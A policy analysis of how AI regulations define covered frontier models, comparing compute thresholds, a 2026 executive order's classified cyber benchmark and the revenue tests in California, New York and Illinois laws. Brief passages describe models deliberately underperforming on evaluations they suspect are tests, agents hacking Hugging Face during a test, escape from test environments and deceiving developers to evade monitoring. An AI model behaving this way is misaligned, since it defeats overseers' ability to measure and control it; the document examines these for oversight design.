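California's text is already stricter than the first of these rules. If a main run uses 9×10^25 operations and fine-tuning adds 14%, the total is about 1.03×10^26. California counts all of it, so the model is covered, whereas under the proposed rule the fine-tuning is too small to count and the model is not covered.

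The corrections for savings are harder to apply. If a developer enlarges a trained model and spends 5×10^25 operations in all, a saving of 20% makes that equivalent to 6.3×10^25, but a saving of 76% makes it 2.1×10^26. The developer's legal duties would depend on which figure in that range an official chose for the technique. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. Such corrections would also remove much of a threshold's appeal, which was that a company could work out in advance, with a multiplication, whether it would cross the threshold.

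A single correction factor does not fully account for distillation. Model B, the distilled copy, took 4×10^24 operations to train. Multiplying by ten gives 4×10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one, even though Model B's teacher took 3×10^26 and is only slightly more capable. New York's RAISE Act addressed this at first by covering distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 removed them.

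Careful drafting can't make a compute threshold account for better algorithms. A developer who finds a way to train the same model with a third of the operations hasn't exploited a loophole, and a counting rule can't include operations that never took place. Governments can only change the threshold or supplement it with another measure.

The defense of compute thresholds that has held up best is that nobody has found another measure of a model that a developer can know before training begins. Loss can be measured only once a model is partly trained. Kaplan thinks it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it might allow a check during development, well before release. But companies' loss figures are not comparable, so a legislature could not yet set one threshold that meant the same thing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company's revenue is available early, but it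 doesn't measure any particular model. If some duties have to start before training, compute is still the best available trigger for them.

### What each line catches in December 2026

No outsider can give an exact count for today, because most developers do not publish their totals. The known figures give a rough picture:

| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Known models above the line, end of 2024 | Around 20 | None |
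| Known models above the line, June 2025 | 33 | At least Grok 3 |
| Early 2026 | More than 33 | A handful |
| Epoch AI's projection | | Roughly 30 by 2027, more than 200 by 2030 |
| Claude models released in 2026 | More than at 10^26, number undisclosed | A minority |
| DeepSeek's models of autumn 2025 | Undisclosed | Missed |
| The four test models, by compute alone | A and C | C |

A threshold of 10^25 operations probably covers most of the strongest models from the large developers, along with a growing number of models that only match GPT-4. The models it misses are mostly distilled models and other small, efficient ones. A threshold of 10^26 covers the very largest training runs, possibly including Mythos and Fable, but misses most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. It also misses many models from other developers if they train as efficiently as Anthropic, but Anthropic believes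 they don't.

The test models are an extreme case of the ranking problem. From most to least training compute, they are the weather forecaster (C), the general agent that is among the world's best at finding software flaws (A), the distilled copy (B) and the biological model (D). A threshold of 10^26 operations, with no other criteria, would cover only the weather forecaster. Lowering it to 10^25 would add the agent. A legislature would have to set a general threshold below 3×10^23 operations to cover the biological model.

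## Capability tests as the definition

The weather forecaster ranks first by compute among the four test models. A test of hacking ability would rank it last, since it can't hack, and would rank Model A, the general agent, at or near the top. The score wouldn't depend on how a developer built the model, so distillation or a better algorithm couldn't keep a skilled model below the threshold.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a capability test to define which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces the order to events in April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

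### Section 3 of the order

The test is in Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Three officials lead the work: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. They had 60 days, until 1 August. The Commerce Department, which was responsible for writing the technical conditions under the 2023 order, is now only one of the bodies they consult.

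They first had to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Such a benchmark is usually a set of tasks, like finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, and the score is the share the model completes. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the order does not define the term.

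The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien, staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, read it as also giving the director the decision on each model. An intelligence agency therefore makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

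The same officials had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", who may get the model well before the public does. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The developer and the government choose the partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure.

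The label covers models that can be useful for defense as well as dangerous. Another section directs CISA to help federal agencies, state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A model that is very good at finding flaws could help a hospital with two IT staff protect its systems.

Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a scheme lawfully, and the order invokes none.

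### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so observers expected to be able to read the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. Staff went through the text with invited companies on 4 August, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

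| | Order of 2 June | Framework, as Axios' sources describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any AI model | Closed-source models only |
| Capability | Score on a classified hacking benchmark | "State-of-the-art", with no clear definition |
| Risk | Not part of the test | A national security risk, with no clear definition |
| Who is involved | The NSA director decides | Officials from several offices carry out the review |
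| Access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | A 30-day review before release, with secure storage, access logs and limits on which employees can use the model |

It is unclear how the two columns relate. Officials may use the hacking score to define a national security risk, or they may require a model both to score high and to be among the best in the world. The second definition would have the same problem as the summit declarations, since a dangerous model could leave the category because a rival overtook it.

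The framework departs furthest from the order's text by excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy says the framework is a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. That is a fair defence of leaving out foreign companies, since a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer, but it does not explain why the review should exclude an American company that plans to publish its weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release would be more useful for that company's model than for one that stays on its developer's servers.

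Outsiders do not know whether the NSA has designated any model. The publicly known government interventions predate the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch of the model. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based".

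The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a progressive think tank that consistently opposes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in June. There is good evidence that the government can delay a release when it wants to, but it is unknown whether the benchmark has played any part in this. If developers feel unable to refuse, though, the scheme's voluntary status no longer excuses keeping the threshold secret.

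### "Super intelligence" and the September accord

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Superintelligence normally means AI that far surpasses people, but agencies must now use the word for everything they used to call AI, presumably including spam filters, so the new name doesn't distinguish between models. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

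On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The first name uses a much broader term than the second. The promises, which include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, concern "frontier AI models", according to the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The six signatories are named, so it is clear which companies the accord covers. It is harder to tell which of their models it covers, and an auditor would have to determine that first.

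### The argument for measuring capability

A capability test directly measures what a model can do, instead of using compute as a proxy. The o3 model, the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and the distilled copies all exposed weaknesses in compute thresholds, but a good test would cover them without special treatment. Tests also remove the need to predict which abilities will appear at which scale, which Sara Hooker thought regulators were too confident they could do.

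Unlike a civilian regulator, the NSA can also presumably build tasks from flaws and methods it could never publish, so the answers won't be in any model's training data. The Congressional Research Service thinks the review window may increase the chance of finding vulnerabilities and routes to abuse early. Rosen, a research director at IAPS, calls the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying covered models important steps towards a more systematic approach.

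### Testing late, and testing hard enough

A test that comes only after training works for the order, because the label leads only to a review before release. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions as close to the final one as possible, according to Axios. But companies want to know sooner whether a model under development is likely to qualify, because a month's delay disrupts a launch.

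The more serious problem is that some dangers arise before release. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, with no customer involved. O'Brien, an IAPS researcher, says companies use their strongest models internally first, sometimes for a long time, and may never release some of them. They might keep a model back because it is too easy to misuse, or because they want it to speed up their own research. The order counts its 30 days back from a release to partners, so the period never begins for a model that stays internal. O'Brien wants the NSA to benchmark such models whatever the developer plans to do with them.

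One reply is to combine compute thresholds with capability tests. Once a training run passed a compute threshold, the developer would test unfinished versions at intervals, and what happened next would depend on the scores. This is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as a first filter, and it seems the best use of both measures. The order has no such filter, so a developer has to guess when to ask.

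The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into any given program on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per program, it will break into about 10% of them. With ten attempts the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and with fifty it is above 99%. If the threshold were 60%, the same model would fall far below it with one attempt per program and above it with ten. Better software around the model also raises the score, for example a tool that lets it run the program and watch where it crashes.

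Officials can make scores comparable by fixing the number of attempts and the tools in advance. But a score is only evidence of the minimum a model can do, because a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service won't stop after ten attempts. Officials should therefore set the threshold some way below the level that worries them, although the definition will then include some models that don't reach that level.

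Time is the other constraint. Bearman, also of IAPS, reports that outside evaluators working with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time allowed. He doubts that government staff alone can keep up with the number of new models, and would let qualified third parties test them too. He wants evaluators to use the whole 30 days and sees value in longer windows. The industry wanted a shorter window and got the draft's 90 days cut to 30. Scores also go out of date, because a model that fails in June may pass in December with better tools, but the order does not mention retesting models after release.

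### Models that suspect a test

Any test relies on the assumption that the model is trying. Some models, though, say they suspect they are being tested. In a test of behavior, such as whether a model deceives its users, that suspicion may lead the model to behave better than usual. On a hacking benchmark, a model might instead do worse on purpose, and its score would then understate what it can do.

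This objection is weaker against capability tests than against behaviour tests. Suspecting a test doesn't give a model a reason to fail it, and evaluators can look for deliberate failure, for example by briefly training the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score rises by more than that training should explain. That takes deeper access than sending the model questions. The order promises the government "access" without specifying how deep, and the depth could matter more than the number of days.

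### Why only hacking?

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would score badly and stay outside the category. Bearman wants the NSA to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and the ability to speed up AI research without human help. Otherwise, he warns, the government might not see other sources of risk until they materialise. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift since the 2023 order towards protection against threats such as cyberattacks. That order's definition included weapons and escape from human control.

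Hacking is a reasonable place to start, partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Nobody can confirm that a model has designed a working pathogen without making the pathogen, so tests in biology rely on substitutes such as expert judgement or harmless stand-in experiments. The NSA also knows far more about software than about microbes. Hacking ability has some bearing on loss of control too, because an agent usually has to exploit a flaw to escape its test environment. But the benchmark measures only a model's ability to break out, so it doesn't show whether the model would do so.

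Other parts of government might fill the gap. NIST made earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results. The "national security risks" in the August framework may also extend to biology, but without a definition, developers can't rely on either interpretation.

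### A pass mark nobody can see

The order keeps the threshold classified and lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It makes sense to hide the tasks because developers who knew them could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and foreign hackers might learn from the list which weaknesses the NSA knows about.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, but not to the topics tested, the scoring rules or the right to appeal. A published threshold score would mean little by itself, since "60% of the tasks" is uninformative to someone who has never seen a task. But the government could release a practice set of similar difficulty and say roughly which score on it corresponds to the threshold. A developer could then estimate months ahead whether its model would reach the threshold, and the real tasks would stay secret.

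The present order also provides no way to appeal. Its final section states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can decline to take part, but that option is of little use if the Center for American Progress is right about the pressure on developers to participate. The centre wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever an administration restricts a model.

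Keeping the framework secret affects companies unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. Officials had previewed it to a select group of companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. This probably does them little immediate harm, because the framework excludes open models and seems unlikely to reach companies with less advanced models. A small company with one very capable closed model is worse off, since it might qualify without having seen the rules. Representative Lori Trahan says that AI governance belongs where it "can be seen and questioned", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would move oversight to a civilian-led framework.

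The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, which leaves nobody to catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since none exist now.

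The proposal would catch technical errors without publishing anything sensitive, and it looks cheap. The assessors would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the Defense Department, which funds much of their work and includes the NSA. They could find a badly designed task, but they seem less likely to complain publicly that the director had set the threshold to suit somebody.

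The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It leaves Congress to consider whether testing should become compulsory for some models. A compulsory scheme could hardly work with the present definition, because a company would face penalties for misjudging a threshold it wasn't allowed to see.

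### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is what a model must be able to do before a rule applies, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a major web browser without help. A risk threshold is how much harm, with what probability, is too much, such as a model raising the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

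Equally capable models can pose different risks. Suppose one company gives a model to fifty vetted security teams, and another publishes the weights of an equally skilled one. The two models have the same benchmark scores, but the second is riskier because criminals can use it and strip out its safeguards. Risk also depends on the world's defences. A model becomes less dangerous once software makers have patched the flaws it can find, even though its abilities haven't changed.

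Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, since harm is what people care about. But estimates of risk are unreliable. To apply the risk threshold above, an official would have to estimate how many criminals would get the model, how many of them would otherwise have failed, and how well their targets would defend themselves. Two honest experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. It describes regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

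The order uses a capability threshold, which is probably right for a line that officials have to apply repeatedly. But the government has not publicly said how much harm the NSA considered acceptable when it chose the score, so outsiders can't argue that the score is too strict or too lenient. The reported framework adds the word "risks" but doesn't quantify them. It also excludes open models, which conflicts with a risk-based approach because their release can't be undone.

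### The four test models under the order

The order was written for models like Model A. It is among the best in the world at finding software flaws, so any sensible threshold would cover it, although its 6×10^25 training operations put it below the 2023 order's compute threshold. The developer could still decline to hand it over. If the developer published the weights, the framework as Axios' sources describe it would not apply, and of the four models, A would be the most dangerous to leave out.

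Model B, the distilled copy, would probably score a little below its teacher. If the teacher clears the capability threshold easily, B does too, whereas any compute threshold above 4×10^24 would miss it. The requirement that a model be state of the art might still exclude B. A firm of 40 people is also unlikely to have been present on 4 August, and may not know that it should ask.

Model C can't read code and would score zero, so the order leaves it alone.

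Model D would also score zero, because a model of DNA and protein sequences can't attack a computer. The 2023 order covered it with a crude special threshold of 10^23 operations. The 2026 order would not cover it, however good it became at designing pathogens.

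## Definitions by the size of the developer: the US state laws

California, New York and Illinois now combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. An accountant can check a company's revenue, whereas the National Security Agency has to test a trained model before it can tell whether the 2026 order covers it. Legislators also like size for political reasons, since it lets them promise start-ups that the heaviest duties won't fall on them.

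### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, measured size by what the developer had spent on training. The final text covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered any model fine-tuned from one of them, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), legislators added the cost condition because critics expected the compute threshold to cover more and more developers as computing became cheaper. In 2024, a run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million to $100 million, so the two conditions nearly coincided. If the price of computing halves, $100 million pays for twice as many operations, and the effective threshold doubles without any amendment. But the condition does not account for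 better algorithms, and as the threshold rises, it misses more of the models that need few operations.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, developers under the earlier bill would have needed safety protocols before training began, a way to shut the whole system down, and an outside auditor. Penalties could have reached 10% of the model's training cost, and 30% for repeat offences.

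Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and the public could get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would have imposed strict standards on even a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

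His first objection has held up well. OpenAI released its o1 models the same month, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The second objection is weaker when the concern is catastrophic harm, because a model that could help someone build a weapon can do so even if nearly all its customers use it for routine tasks.

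A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a test of the company's revenue. The new bill required much less of developers, so a badly placed boundary would do less damage, and Newsom may have signed it without changing his mind about regulating by size.

### The two tiers of SB 53

The definitions build on one another, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows:

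- A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to many distinct tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it.
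- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- An affiliate is anyone who controls the company, whom the company controls, or who shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries.

The last part of the third definition matters when a company builds on another developer's model. If a hospital software firm fine-tunes a frontier model that another company trained with 3×10^26 operations, the new model is also a frontier model because its total includes the original run. But the firm used only a tiny fraction of that computing power, so it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer. New York later copied the wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that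 only host, license or build on other developers' models fall outside that law.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A lower-tier developer's report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this information would appear on an ordinary product page.

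The duties that concern safety apply to developers that meet the revenue test. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. It must also include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

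Earlier versions of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Amendments in September 2025 raised it to $500 million, which the committee lists among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's risk definition. That definition had covered any foundation model that a large developer made, so the bill had looked more like regulation of companies.

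The bill came to cover fewer companies and models but also smaller disasters. Its casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 people, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, to more than 50 in the final law.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53, and modelled its test on SB 1047. The first version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. Nearly every duty fell on a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to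 train frontier models.

This version specified how to calculate the cost, which is the main difficulty with a test based on money. Developers had to price the final training run at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when training started, so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount couldn't lower the cost counted under the law. The cost of failed attempts and earlier experiments was excluded.

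The distillation clause had little effect on small developers. A start-up with one distilled model that cost $6 million had a frontier model, but it was not a large developer until its total spending passed $100 million, which would have taken 17 such models. The clause mattered mostly for companies that also trained very large models, because they could not avoid the Act by releasing only the smaller copies.

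When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, she and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to replace those tests, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and put California's definitions in its place almost word for word. It removed the cost floor and the distillation clause, and measured a developer's size by revenue instead of spending. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

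New York kept some provisions of its own. A large frontier developer must file a statement of who owns it, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The public will be able to see which companies consider themselves covered, which California does not offer. The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so the revenue threshold also determines who can face those penalties.

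Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It has the same compute and revenue thresholds, but unlike the other two laws, it requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

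Members of Congress have begun to borrow the states' wording. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The draft uses the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it also sets a revenue floor for the lower tier, so a company with revenue of $50 million or less would have no duties as a frontier developer. In July the two sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which uses a different test of size.

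| Text | Frontier model | Strictest duties fall on | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Any developer of a covered model | Mass casualties or over $500 million in damage |
| SB 53 | Foundation model, over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |
| RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Over 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion |
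| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Close to SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Foundation model, over 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Close to SB 53, but not limited to one incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Foundation model, over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, within 36 months | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |

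Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed independent organisations would assess how well these "very large" developers manage catastrophic risk. The bill also has a middle tier of "large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

### What counts as a catastrophe

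Even for a large company with a covered model, most of the duties concern only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
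- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Each condition excludes some harms. If criminals used a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but they would arguably come from a million separate incidents. Helping a bomber who uses ordinary explosives is excluded because the weapon is not on the list. Bad medical advice to thousands of patients is excluded because the model has not done any of the three things. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. CSIS notes that the European approach also counts violations of rights and environmental harm.

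The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face would probably not have been reportable even if the agents ran on a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations, since nobody was hurt.

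The original RAISE Act had a wider definition, which included a frontier model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A model's escape from a test environment could well have qualified. New York dropped this provision when it adopted California's wording. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it caused an injury.

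### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan published the fullest argument for company-based rules at the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, after Ball joined the White House science office. They accept that laws routinely use proxies, but they consider training compute a poor and worsening one. They propose regulating companies based on what they spend. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

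Their main reason is that much of the danger lies in how a company works rather than in any particular model. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret badly, so that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models with it. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to catch such problems. Risks can also come from combining models. Suppose a company's best agent can't provide dangerous information about pathogens, but a much weaker model at the same company can. Both could pass under a rule that assesses each model separately, although someone who connected them would have a dangerous system.

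They compare this with banking and medicine. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. They regulate banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe product dangerous. AI models are more like a bank's products, since developers keep changing them and people keep finding new ways to attack them.

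A company-based rule also avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune released models, combine them and add tools to them. A law that requires a report for each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new, and SB 53 leaves large developers to work out much of this in their own frameworks. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in whatever it was training or running.

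Finally, they expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models, and think legislators without technical training can follow it more easily. This seems right, and Anthropic's 2026 models strengthen the argument. SB 53 requires no transparency report for any of these models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if a larger model makes Anthropic a large frontier developer. A rule that applied to Anthropic as a company could cover all of them.

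SB 53 mixes the two approaches. A model triggers the law, but the framework must describe the company's internal governance, its security for unreleased weights and its own use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

### Objections to a size test

Size-based definitions leave out small companies with capable models, which was Newsom's complaint in 2024. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need additional legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that rules for the largest developers would not be enough if many firms could build models that help make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily to make infrastructure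 more resilient, and argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules because the newest dangers would appear first at those companies.

That reply justifies having a size test but not relying on it alone. The test works while dangerous abilities appear first in large companies and spread slowly, but distillation speeds their spread. A size test is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should look for new dangers and report them, but a poor way to decide who may release a model with a known danger.

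Revenue is also an imperfect measure of size. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing could train a model with 10^27 operations and remain in California's lower tier, with its seven-item report. A company whose revenue jumps from $450 million in one year to $4 billion in the next stays in the lower tier throughout the second year, because only the previous calendar year's revenue counts. A threshold based on AI development spending would catch both companies sooner. The FRONTIER Act uses spending and recalculates it every month, but it also requires $50 million in revenue, so the start-up would still avoid the Act's two upper tiers.

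But spending is harder to audit than revenue. Someone has to decide how much of a search engine company's research budget went to general-purpose AI, and the company has a reason to give a low figure. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this by counting expenses regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts.

A developer could try to stay under a size threshold by spreading its revenue or research budget over several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have dealt with this for decades in bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that so few companies train frontier models that an evasion would be obvious. The state laws already count companies under common control as one. The difficult cases are partnerships in which a large technology company owns a large minority stake in the developer and supplies most of its computing. SB 53 does not define how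 much influence amounts to control, and if the larger company were found to control the developer, its revenue alone would put the developer over the $500 million threshold.

Under the affiliate rule, a 40-person research team owned by a supermarket chain would become part of a large frontier developer as soon as it started a training run above 10^26 operations, whatever the team itself earned. This is probably fair, since the parent can pay for lawyers. SB 53 may leave a gap when a model is sold, because it defines a developer as someone who trained a frontier model. A company that bought one outright would not literally qualify. The original RAISE Act closed this gap by passing the duties to a buyer who acquired all the rights.

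Critics also worry that a size test burdens large firms for harmless models. A law that used revenue alone would do this, because it would cover a bank's spam filter. The state laws avoid the problem by also requiring a frontier model. As a result, a dangerous model escapes the strictest duties if either its training run or its developer is too small.

### The four test models under SB 53 and the original RAISE Act

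The costs below assume $1 million per 10^24 operations, which is close to 2024 rental prices. The last column applies Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test.

| Model | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | $1 billion a year on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general agent, 6×10^25, $10 billion in revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| B: distilled copy, 4×10^24, firm of 40 people | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
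| C: weather forecaster, 2×10^26 | Not covered | Covered, if a private company trained it | Not covered |
| D: biological sequences, 3×10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless a large AI developer made it |

SB 53 covers none of the four models. The original RAISE Act covers only the weather forecaster, Model C, because it applied to any AI model, not just foundation models. Training Model C would have cost about $200 million, which also makes its developer a "large developer". New York's amendment removed Model C from coverage by adopting California's definition of a foundation model.

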